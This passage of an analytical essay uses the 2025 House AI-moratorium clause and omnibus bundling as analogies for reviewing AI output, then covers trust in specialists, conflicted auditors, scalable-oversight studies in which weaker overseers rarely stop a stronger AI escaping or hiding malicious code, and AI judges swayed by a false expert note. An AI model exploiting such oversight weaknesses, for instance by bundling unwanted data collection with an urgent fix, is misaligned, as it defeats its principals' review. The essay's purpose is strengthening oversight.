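### The AI clause on pages 278 and 279

On 22 May 2025 the US House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which combined tax cuts, spending cuts and much else, by 215 votes to 214. A clause on two of its 1,037 pages would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI. According to The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025), the final text reached the floor at 10:40 the night before, about eight hours before the vote. Someone reading without a break would have had 28 seconds a page. On 3 June Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, wrote that she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had.

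Other people knew about the clause much earlier. *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) traces the idea to a May 2024 proposal by Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, asked four technology executives about it at a hearing in early May 2025. The Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee published the text on 11 May, and his committee debated it during a 26-hour session. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, argued that Congress should regulate AI instead of the states. Kathy Castor, a Democrat, read out letters of opposition from four organisations. *Full Committee Markup* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2025) records that the committee voted 29 to 24 against an amendment by Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat, to remove the clause, and approved the section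 containing it by the same margin.

The warnings continued until the vote. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that Luz Rivas, another Democrat, tried to have the clause removed before the bill reached the floor, but the Rules Committee refused. A subcommittee debated the clause at a hearing the day before the House voted, and Brendan Boyle, also a Democrat, says he raised it in the floor debate.

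Greene told Fox News that she should have "been able to trust Republicans". She had deferred to her own party, but the Republicans who knew the clause best wanted it. The people warning against it were Democrats who opposed the whole bill, so she probably learned little from their objection to one clause. A reviewer who rejects everything creates the same difficulty, because the one objection that matters is hard to tell from the rest.

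More time on the last night might not have helped. Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, also said that he had voted for the bill without knowing about a clause that limited judges' power to enforce contempt rulings. That clause had left committee three weeks before the House vote, and the AI clause had been public for 11 days. Greene had time to learn about the AI clause, but apparently nobody she trusted had the job of telling her. Because the margin was one vote, she could probably have negotiated its removal.

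### How the Senate removed it

The bill was a *reconciliation bill*, a type of budget bill that can pass the Senate by a simple majority, without a filibuster. The Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions in these bills that do not serve the budget. A plain ban on state laws would probably have broken that rule, so Cruz rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband grants, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025). The bill added $500 million to an existing $42.45 billion programme.

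The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, cleared the new version but then reopened her review. Cruz had said that the clause covered only the new $500 million, but Arnold and Bullock (2025), who work on AI law, concluded that a court would most likely apply it to the whole programme. *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (Axios, 2025) reports that she allowed the clause on condition that the text plainly excluded the older money. Arnold and Bullock thought their concerns still applied to the draft of 30 June. A reviewer's conditional approval is of little use unless somebody checks that the final text meets the condition.

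By then, opponents had had more than five weeks to organise since the House vote. They included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had objected in May because her state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, so Greene's discovery did not start the Senate opposition. Cruz offered Blackburn a five-year version with exemptions. She agreed, then changed her mind and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the clause. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it after four in the morning on 1 July.

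The margin makes the outcome look more certain than it was. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, report that Cruz himself voted to remove the clause, and quote a campaigner who thought that only hours earlier it might have survived. Once a provision is sure to lose, its supporters gain little by voting for it. It seems to have mattered most that the states affected had time to object and that senators could vote on the clause without voting on the tax cuts.

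### Why legislatures bundle anyway

Some worthwhile measures can pass only as a package. Suppose each of three legislators wants a local project worth +5 to her own district and −2 to each of the other two. Every project loses 2–1 in a separate vote. Together, the three give each district 5 − 2 − 2 = +1, so everyone gains from the package.

A majority can also use the same method to benefit itself while harming everyone else. If each project costs the other districts 3, two members can bundle only their own projects and gain 2 each, while the third district loses 6.

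Krutz studied data on bills from many Congresses and interviewed people who worked there. He found that omnibus bills peaked in the 1980s at about a fifth of major legislation, and that nearly all of those he identified became law. Krutz concludes that they are efficient for Congress as an institution because they get measures past committee turf wars and veto threats. His later study with Cullison found that bills shared by several committees often stall. Putting them into a larger bill is one way to avoid this. But efficiency in this sense means that Congress reaches decisions, which doesn't show that the decisions are good. The success rate is also high partly because leaders try to assemble only packages that will pass.

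Bundling spreads influence beyond the party leaders who are usually pictured deciding a package's contents in private. Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson, in *More Effective Than We Thought*, used software that detects reused text, much like a plagiarism checker, to find bills that became law as provisions of other bills. Over the two decades covered by their LegBranch summary, *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, about half of the bills that became law did so inside another bill. Counting these "hitchhikers" doubled the number of members who had at least one bill become law, and their sponsors were more likely to belong to the minority party or to hold no leadership post. The method shows whose text became law, but not whether anyone examined that text before it passed.

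Reynolds and Hanson (2023), in *Just How Unorthodox?*, studied this question in omnibus spending bills. They interviewed ten people, mostly current and former congressional staff, and used text matching to trace 235 non-spending measures in packages from 2007 to 2016 back to 374 separate bills. Members had already introduced 94% of these measures as separate bills. The measures had gone through fewer formal committee steps than other important laws, but the interviewees said that leaders almost never included one until the responsible committee had approved its content. Staff on a natural resources committee, for example, checked maps with the relevant agency before clearing a public land bill. The senior Democrat and the senior Republican from each chamber, known as the "Four Corners", also had to agree.

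The study is good evidence that measures can be scrutinized without a hearing. But several interviewees were describing the quality of their own work, and no one keeps a list of the measures that leaders turned down. Reynolds and Hanson also left out riders that restrict how agencies use their money, which are often the most contentious part of a spending bill.

The AI clause received committee scrutiny but didn't have the agreement of both parties. Republicans could pass a reconciliation bill without Democratic votes, so they didn't need to satisfy the people most likely to object. A Four Corners rule would probably have stopped the clause in May.

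Even when specialists examine a package, other members may be unable to tell. The political scientist James Curry argued in *Legislating in the Dark* (2015) that House leaders and committee chairs gain influence by controlling what other members know about a bill and when they learn it. A member who sees the text only hours before the vote has to rely on a summary from people who want the bill to pass. So even if the expertise that Reynolds and Hanson found is real, it may not give an ordinary member a sound reason to defer.

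### Changes after the specialists have approved

Someone has to combine the separately approved parts, and the text can change while they do it. This has happened in conferences between the House and Senate, because neither chamber can amend the version that comes back. Grossman (2006) argues in *Tricameral Legislating* that this made conferences a third house of Congress, usually controlled by a few senior members of the majority party.

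His main example is a 2004 spending package. In 2003, regulators had decided to raise the limit on how much of the country one broadcasting company's stations could reach from 35% to 45%. The House voted 400–21 for a bill blocking the change, and the Senate voted 55–40 to overturn the regulators' whole decision. Ted Stevens, a Republican senator, said his committee had copied the House wording so that the House–Senate conference could not remove it. The conference leaders still set the limit at 39%, which let two large companies keep all their stations. They also dropped a provision on overtime pay that both chambers had supported. Both chambers knew this and approved the package anyway, because rejecting it risked a government shutdown.

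Later that year, staff inserted a rider that almost nobody knew about during overnight conference negotiations. It let the chairmen of the two spending committees, or anyone they chose, see any person's tax returns without facing penalties for misusing them. Both chairmen said they had not known about it. The House passed the 3,000-page package before an aide to Senator Kent Conrad spotted the rider. Because the Senate could no longer amend the text, party leaders held the finished bill back from the president until both chambers passed a second bill cancelling the rider.

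Grossman chose striking cases to support his argument, so they don't show how often conferences misbehaved. But they do show that neither expert review nor majority support protects a provision if someone can rewrite it afterwards. The same problem arises wherever leaders assemble the final text. Republicans changed the AI clause between committee and floor, adding an exemption for state laws that impose criminal penalties. According to IAPP, they had consulted consumer protection groups first, so a late change can also be an improvement.

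### Rules that legislatures have tried

**Reading time.** The House has long required a three-day wait before it votes on a conference report, but the majority can waive this requirement. Grossman, citing Democratic staff of the Rules Committee, reports that all 28 procedural rules for conference reports in the 2003–04 Congress waived every objection based on it. The table gives the time between a late version of each bill and the House vote.

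| Bill | Pages | Hours | Pages per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending package, 2003 | 1,500 | 12 | 2.1 |
| Defence, 2003 | 900 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Medicare, 2003 | 850 | 29 | 0.5 |
| One Big Beautiful Bill, 2025 | 1,037 | 8 | 2.2 |

A waiting period works only if the people in a hurry can't cancel it and somebody uses the time to read the package. Greene missed a clause that had been public for 11 days, while Conrad's aide found the tax clause under severe time pressure.

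Most US state constitutions limit a bill to a single subject. Judges can then strike down riders, but they have to decide what counts as one subject, and "health" or "public safety" can cover almost anything. In 2004 a Louisiana judge struck down a constitutional amendment against same-sex marriage for having more than one object, although 78% of voters had approved it. The state's supreme court reversed him within months.

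Lawmakers can use budgets to get around such rules because budgets touch every subject. Louisiana exempts its general spending bill. California also has a single-subject rule, but its lawmakers put policy changes into "trailer bills" that accompany the budget. A CalMatters commentary (2025) describes one that would have delayed tougher penalties for dangerous drivers until 2029, although the legislature had approved those penalties almost unanimously. The rules may still prevent some riders, but it is hard to know how many because riders that nobody tried to attach leave no record.

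**Separate votes.** Voting on one provision by itself directly addresses the rider arithmetic, as the Senate's 99–1 vote did. But leaders can often decide whether such a vote takes place, and in the House, Rivas could not get one on the floor. Separate votes can also undo a fair bargain. If the three members in the earlier example had to vote on each project separately, they would lose a package that benefited them all.

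Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object that part of a reconciliation bill does not serve the budget. If the objection succeeds, that part comes out and the rest of the bill stays (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Gorman (2025) notes that the rule also applies to conference reports, so senators can object to late additions too. Waiving the rule takes 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, which usually requires support from both parties.

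This requirement seems to make a large difference. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process*, senators raised 83 formal objections between 1985 and 2022 and won 73 of them at least in part. They rejected 60 of 69 attempts to waive the rule. The record understates the rule's effect by omitting provisions that leaders removed in advance, and overstates it by omitting those they successfully disguised. The AI clause passed the parliamentarian's review after Cruz tied it to money. The Byrd rule tests whether a provision concerns the budget, not whether it is a good idea, so it can delay or narrow a bad provision without stopping it.

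### Packages of AI output

A principal can require each change from an AI system to have one purpose, which makes an unrelated part easier to notice. This may not help a reviewer judge each part, since Akinwande and colleagues found no benefit from splitting bundles of independent code changes. But it lets the principal reject one change without losing the others. However, "purpose" can be read as broadly as "subject", and an agent could describe almost anything as improving the payments system. A better test is whether the principal could sensibly want one part without the other. If so, the parts belong in separate changes.

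Even a change with one purpose may have parts that the principal wants to reject. The AI should therefore submit parts that work independently wherever possible, and explain any dependency that prevents this. Suppose an agent submits an urgent security repair together with a new feature that collects more customer data. If the two come as one change, the principal may accept data collection it would otherwise refuse, just to close the security hole. Legislators face the same pressure when rejecting a spending bill would cause a government shutdown.

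The best defence of omnibus bills is that bundling lets legislators compensate one another for their votes. This mostly doesn't apply when a single principal approves an AI's work, because that principal doesn't need anyone else's vote. It may apply inside a company when several teams must approve a release and each wants something from it. There are also technical reasons to keep parts together. Making half of a database change may be worse than making none of it, and splitting a change into twenty pieces means a reviewer must make twenty decisions without having any less to read.

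Once the parts are assembled, the whole needs another review. Software makes some of this much easier than it is in a legislature. A program can compare the assembled version with the approved parts and list every difference, and GitHub can automatically cancel an approval if the author changes the code afterwards. Every difference, even one the assembler calls minor, should go back to the reviewer responsible for that part. If there is no time for this, the principal can leave out the late addition or limit what it can do. Grossman similarly proposed that courts interpret narrowly any provision that did not appear in both chambers' versions.

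A list of differences would have revealed the tax-return clause immediately, but it can't reveal a fault caused by combining unchanged parts for the first time. The upload and plug-in modules in the earlier example would pass such a comparison, although they were unsafe together. Someone has to test the assembled system for these faults and have the authority to hold back one module while the rest goes ahead.

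## When is it safe to take a specialist's word?

However a principal divides the work, it accepts many verdicts it cannot check. As the philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), this is often rational, and nobody can avoid it entirely. Suppose a cardiologist has good evidence that an irregular heartbeat is harmless, and the patient has good reason to believe the cardiologist has it. Then the patient also has good reason to believe the heartbeat is harmless, even though his reasons are about the cardiologist and not the heart. Hardwig thought that a patient who reads up on the condition and makes his own diagnosis is less rational than one who defers.

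Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent some 50 person-years collecting the data, and one of the five groups that analysed it spent another 60. No author could have done the whole experiment, and many didn't know how their colleagues had arrived at particular numbers. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence themselves, or only the group knows them. A similar question arises when a dozen reviewers approve a million-line program part by part.

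Hardwig's argument for deferring to experts works only if the principal has good reason to think the expert did the work and is reporting it honestly. He accepted that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. Fellow experts can worry less about motives because they can test the expert's argument themselves. Hardwig left open how a layperson should choose between experts.

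### What a layperson can find out

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how someone who can't judge a subject can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He listed five kinds of evidence, which the table applies to AI reviewers.

| Evidence | How a layperson can use it | With an AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | See whether one expert answers the other's points and gets no answer back | Weak, because a model can write a fluent reply to almost anything |
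| Agreement from other experts | Count those who reached their view independently | Weak if the reviewers share a model or training data |
| Ratings by other experts, including credentials | Check who trained or certified the expert | Test scores help if the test resembles the work |
| Interests and biases | Discount an expert who gains from one answer | The model earns nothing, but its training may have rewarded approval |
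| Track record | Compare past claims with what happened | Potentially the best evidence, if the model stays the same |

Evidence about a specialist's interests is often the easiest to get. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may also choose to fund studies of their most promising drugs. A layperson would still be right to treat the two groups of studies differently.

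Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be the best evidence of whether to trust them. People who can't judge an expert's claims when they are made can still use this evidence, because many claims become easy to check later. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether it happens. Similarly, a principal who can't assess a reviewer's claim that a change won't slow down a website can measure the website's speed a week after release. But some claims, such as that a model would never deceive its developers, may not become checkable until it is too late.

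### Knowledge, and a reason to be honest

The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins modelled how a voter can learn from someone better informed. In their model, a speaker who may be ignorant or lying tells the voter which of two options is better (Lupia 2004, *Models from: The Democratic Dilemma*). Without outside pressure, the voter can learn only from a speaker who may know something and probably wants the same result.

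Let *k* be the chance that the speaker knows the answer, and *c* the chance that the speaker shares the voter's interests. If each option is equally likely to be the better one, a voter who follows the advice chooses correctly with probability

½ + *k*(*c* − ½).

With *k* at 0.8 and *c* at 0.9, that is 82%. If *c* falls to 0.5, it is 50%, so the voter does no better than a coin toss, however much the speaker knows.

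Outside forces can make up for missing trust. Keep *k* at 0.8 and *c* at 0.5, and suppose a fact-checker replaces the advice with the truth 40% of the time. The voter is then right 70% of the time. If instead the penalty for lying exceeds anything the speaker could gain from it, every speaker who knows the answer gives it, and the voter is right 90% of the time. A third force is observable effort, since a speaker who works to be heard must think the choice matters. Lupia and McCubbins tested the model by having people predict coin tosses on the advice of others. As expected, advice was most useful when penalties or checks were strong enough.

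Penalties may work less well on an AI reviewer than on a human one. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that economic theories of delegation assume an agent with its own interests, which the principal can align through incentives. An AI system may have picked up unwanted dispositions in training, and the threat of losing future work might not affect them. Developers can penalise false verdicts during training, but only the ones they catch. Verification is easier to apply to an AI reviewer than penalties are, because a principal can recheck a random sample of its verdicts without knowing its motives.

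A log can show every file an AI reviewer opened and every test it ran, but a long log doesn't guarantee that the verdict follows from the investigation. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) gave four AI judges tools for inspecting the finished work of AI agents, then added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had previously got right. In the two Claude judges, these reversals were more common when the judge had investigated for longer. Harder cases probably take longer, so the longer investigation may not have caused the reversals. Even so, the result is another reason to collect each reviewer's verdict before showing that reviewer anyone else's.

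### Ratings that the seller paid for

Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks combined thousands of home loans into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. Investors who couldn't examine the loans relied on the grades. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that one agency, Moody's, had given its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the securities that received that grade in 2006. The commission blamed pressure from the firms that paid for the ratings, as well as Moody's pursuit of market share, flawed models and shortage of staff.

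A seller's freedom to choose its rating agency can inflate grades even if every agency is honest. Suppose each of three agencies mistakenly gives a top grade to 20% of bad securities, and their mistakes are independent. A seller who consults all three and publishes only the best grade gets a top grade for 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of its bad securities. An AI company that tries several auditors before hiring one could benefit in the same way.

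### Boeing employees who checked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff or technical knowledge to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. It contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

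The House transportation committee's 2020 report describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake. The pilot considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test but didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived possible undue pressure.

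These employees had the knowledge that Lupia and McCubbins require, but their careers depended on the company they were checking. Delegation also left the FAA less able to ask good questions. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the agency hadn't known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. AI oversight has the same weakness if an auditor relies on tests that the developer designed and ran, or if a model writes both a program and its tests.

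### An expert outside his field

In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons, who had died suddenly about a year apart. Roy Meadow, an eminent paediatrician, told the jury that the chance of two unexplained natural deaths in a family like hers was one in 73 million. He got this figure by squaring an estimate of one in 8,543 for a single death. Squaring is correct only if the two deaths are unrelated, but brothers share genes and a home, so a second death may be much more likely after a first. The figure also wasn't the chance that Clark was innocent, because mothers very rarely murder two babies either.

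The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results. The judges added that they would probably have allowed the appeal on the statistics too.

Meadow was an expert on children's health, and the jury had no easy way to notice that he had moved on to statistics. Willard (1990) observes in *Authority* that experts also depend on authority, especially when a claim crosses from one field into another. An AI reviewer that performs well on security tests may add, in the same confident tone, that a change complies with privacy law. The principal should accept the reviewer's verdicts only in the fields where it has tested the reviewer.

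### A name that outlasted the work

Arthur Andersen was among the most respected accounting firms in the United States for much of the twentieth century. In June 2001 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, found that the firm had issued false and misleading audit reports on Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company, for 1992 to 1996. Andersen paid a $7 million penalty and continued to audit the energy company Enron. That November Enron admitted that investors could not rely on its accounts since 1997, which Andersen had approved, and within weeks it was bankrupt.

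Payment probably mattered here too. A Senate investigation found that Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. But the firm's name had kept its value even after a regulator publicly found serious faults in its work.

Reputations change slowly because they average over many years. Suppose an AI reviewer was right about 950 of its first 1,000 items, and an update then lowers its accuracy to 70%. After another 100 items, its overall accuracy is still 93%, although its accuracy on the last 100 is 70%. Developers often change a model and keep its name, so the principal should start a new record with each version and give the most weight to recent results.

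### Who chooses the AI auditors?

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The underlying accord is nonbinding, according to a description quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and companies face no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), so the auditors may start work before there are agreed standards to audit against.

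Each company will hire its own auditor, as the sellers of mortgage securities did. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this arrangement can make audits less truthful. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied factories that had to pay for audits of their own pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Pollution is also far easier to measure again than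 the safety of an AI model.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published terms that protect some of their outside reviewers in other ways. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) gives six METR staff access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's November terms cover the four organisations that assess its safety work from inside.

| | Anthropic, for METR | OpenAI, for its four assessors |
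|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports | Assessors publish independently |
| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's terms for METR look stronger, mainly because METR has broader access. But Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish, so the comparison depends on the evaluator. A right to publish helps when a reviewer finds a problem and wants to report it, but it helps less when a reviewer searches less thoroughly out of worry that the company might not invite them back.

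Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't dismiss them. US national banks pay fees that fund their regulator, so being paid by the party under review doesn't always destroy a reviewer's independence. Letting that party choose its reviewer may do more harm. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form, which moved it to a regulator that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later criticised as weak. Companies could reduce this problem by letting an independent body assign their auditors for fixed terms.

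### Reviewers weaker than the system they review

An honest, independent reviewer may still know less than the AI it is checking. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how much this matters by having language models play four games. In each, an overseer tried to stop an opponent that was working against it. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn a gap in points into a chance of winning. A player who is *d* points behind wins with probability

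1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

so a player 400 points behind wins about one game in 11. Each model had one rating for general ability, and separate ratings for its skill as an overseer and as an opponent in each game. The table gives the overseer's estimated chance of success when the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
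| Finding hidden malicious behaviour in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping, in a role-play | 9.4% |

The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Chains can help a great deal when overseers have an advantage at the game. Suppose that overseers are 600 points better at the game than opponents of equal general ability, and that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. A system 1,000 points ahead of the overseer in general ability is then 400 points ahead at the game, and the overseer wins 9% of the time. With four intermediate models spaced 200 points apart, each overseer is 400 points ahead at the game and wins 91% of the time,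 so all five steps succeed 62% of the time.

When the task favours the system under review, adding steps of oversight lowers the chance of success. If that system has a 100-point Elo advantage over a reviewer of equal ability, and the total ability gap is 200 points, oversight in one step succeeds 15% of the time. Splitting the gap into two equal steps reduces that to 6%. A principal should therefore look for checks that give the reviewer an advantage, such as letting it run the code or see files that the system under review can't change.

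Engels and colleagues optimistically assume that the steps don't affect each other and that a model becomes trustworthy once its overseer has won. But the overseers in their study faced opponents that were playing to win, while much faulty AI output contains ordinary mistakes that nobody is hiding.

People can do badly even when they have time to check and nobody is trying to fool them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that GPT-4, a 2023 model, was usually but not always right. For each question, they saw its answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to investigate.

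GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 74%, or 73% with the suggestions, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer. On average, their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as confirmation. Extra time evidently doesn't make laypeople like these participants useful reviewers, though Recchia and colleagues caution that experts or better methods might do better.

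In a well-known 2022 experiment, people working with an AI beat both people and AI alone. A reanalysis found that, on factual questions, participants who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. This suggests that participants may have done well by answering what they knew and otherwise deferring to the model. That strategy improves on the AI's answers only where the person knows something the AI doesn't, which will happen less often as models improve.

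### Checking an expert without repeating the work

A principal can measure a reviewer's skill by planting errors. Airports test screeners this way by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary luggage. Suppose a principal adds 50 faults to a program, and the reviewer finds 40 of them along with 16 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer catches about 80% of them, so the program had about 20 real faults and about four remain. With only 50 planted faults, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. Even if the reviewer found all 50, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%.

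Faults planted to test a reviewer need to look natural, and the principal has to remove them all afterwards. AI reviewers are easy to test this way because they can examine thousands of planted faults, although a model that recognises a test may try harder than usual. For tests of reasoning, *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, provides worked solutions with errors already marked.

A track record is based on real faults, so it avoids the problem of artificial ones, but it takes longer to build. The principal should record each verdict before the outcome is known, then check a random sample of approved items as well as those that later caused trouble. Otherwise a reviewer who approves everything will look reliable whenever faults stay hidden.

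A principal can also examine the reviewer's reasons. US courts do this when they review decisions by expert agencies, as Caputo (2025) explains in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*. Judges often can't tell whether a technical decision is right, but they can check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court overturned an agency's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. The agency had concluded that automatic belts might do little good because people could detach them, but it hadn't considered requiring airbags instead. The judges could notice that omission without knowing how many lives airbags would save.

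Anthropic argued that its model Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating research because it couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR pointed out that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, since most of the company's tests had become too easy for the model. A reader who knows nothing about AI research can see why the opinions of 16 employees are limited evidence.

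Checking a reviewer's stated reasons is less reliable if they aren't the real ones, and an AI model's account of its reasoning can be unfaithful. The check would still catch some errors. Brown and colleagues found that in 67% to 75% of the Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge had investigated, reached the right conclusion in its own words and then deferred to the supposed expert. A second reader could notice that the verdict contradicted the judge's findings.

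Finally, the principal can pay a rival to challenge the specialist. The payment should depend on faults that the rival can demonstrate, since paying for every objection would encourage false alarms. Suppose a program has a 20% chance of a serious fault, and the rival would find such a fault 60% of the time. If the rival finds nothing, the chance of a serious fault falls to 9%. If the rival usually missed such faults, finding nothing would barely lower the chance from 20%.

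Seeing opposing arguments can also help people resist a confident wrong answer. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues with 192 participants, GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. People who used it were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they first saw arguments for both answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a longer version of the paper, adds that the opposing arguments improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong. But participants who saw both sides did no better overall than the model alone.

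### Faults that the principal wouldn't recognise

All four methods seem to test only what the principal can already recognise. Someone has to know about an error to plant it, and a track record includes only the failures that somebody noticed. Reasons can look complete and still be wrong, and a rival has to convince a judge who may not understand the objection. A reviewer could pass every test and still miss the faults that matter most. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives a reason to expect this from AI research. Training a system on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice, so the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

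The effect could be large in the planted-fault example, where the reviewer found 80% of the planted faults and 16 real ones. If the real faults were harder to find and the reviewer caught only 40% of them, the program had 40 real faults and 24 remain, instead of the four implied by the 80% rate.

The best reply is that recognising a fault is often much easier than finding it. A principal who could never have found a security hole can watch a rival use it to steal a test password. Similarly, a specialist or a stronger AI can plant a fault that the principal would never have noticed, then prove it is real by making the program fail. The tests can therefore cover faults well beyond those the principal could discover alone, provided that someone can demonstrate them or events will reveal them.

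A specialist's verdict can be tested for a large share of software faults, and for mistakes in mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Much less can be tested in a research report whose conclusion depends on judgment, or in a claim about how a model will behave in a situation that nobody can safely create. In those cases, a specialist's good record on easier questions is only weak evidence that the verdict is right. If a wrong verdict could do serious and irreversible harm, the principal shouldn't rely on the specialist's word alone. It can limit what the system can do, or refuse the output until someone finds a way to test it.

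## How should separate verdicts be combined?

A principal who trusts every reviewer still has to combine their verdicts into one decision, and the best way to do that depends on what the reviewers examined. If ten reviewers all judged the same program, the correct verdicts can outweigh a wrong one. If each judged a different tenth of the program, the other verdicts can't make up for a mistake, because only one reviewer checked each part.

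### Several reviewers with the same question

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that a majority can be more reliable than its members. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three reviewers is right 90% of the time and a majority vote of nine is right 98% of the time. The figure approaches 100% as the panel grows. This works only if reviewers are right more than half the time. Below that, the majority is less reliable than its members. If nine reviewers are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 27% of the time.

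These figures assume that one reviewer's mistake on an item doesn't make another's more likely. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that several reviewers tend to make on the same items, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when reviewers err on exactly the same items. Suppose two reviewers each get 20% of items wrong. The second also fails on 20% of the items the first gets wrong if their errors are independent, but on 44% of them if ρ = 0.3.

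A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys converts *n* reviewers into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Ten reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.7 independent reviewers, or 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3). Adding reviewers cancels out the mistakes they make separately but not the ones they share, so the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 3.3 here.

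| Reviewers | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The effective number measures how much separate evidence a panel provides, not how accurate the panel is. Three excellent reviewers with overlapping errors may be better than ten poor ones with independent errors.

### How often AI reviewers make the same mistakes

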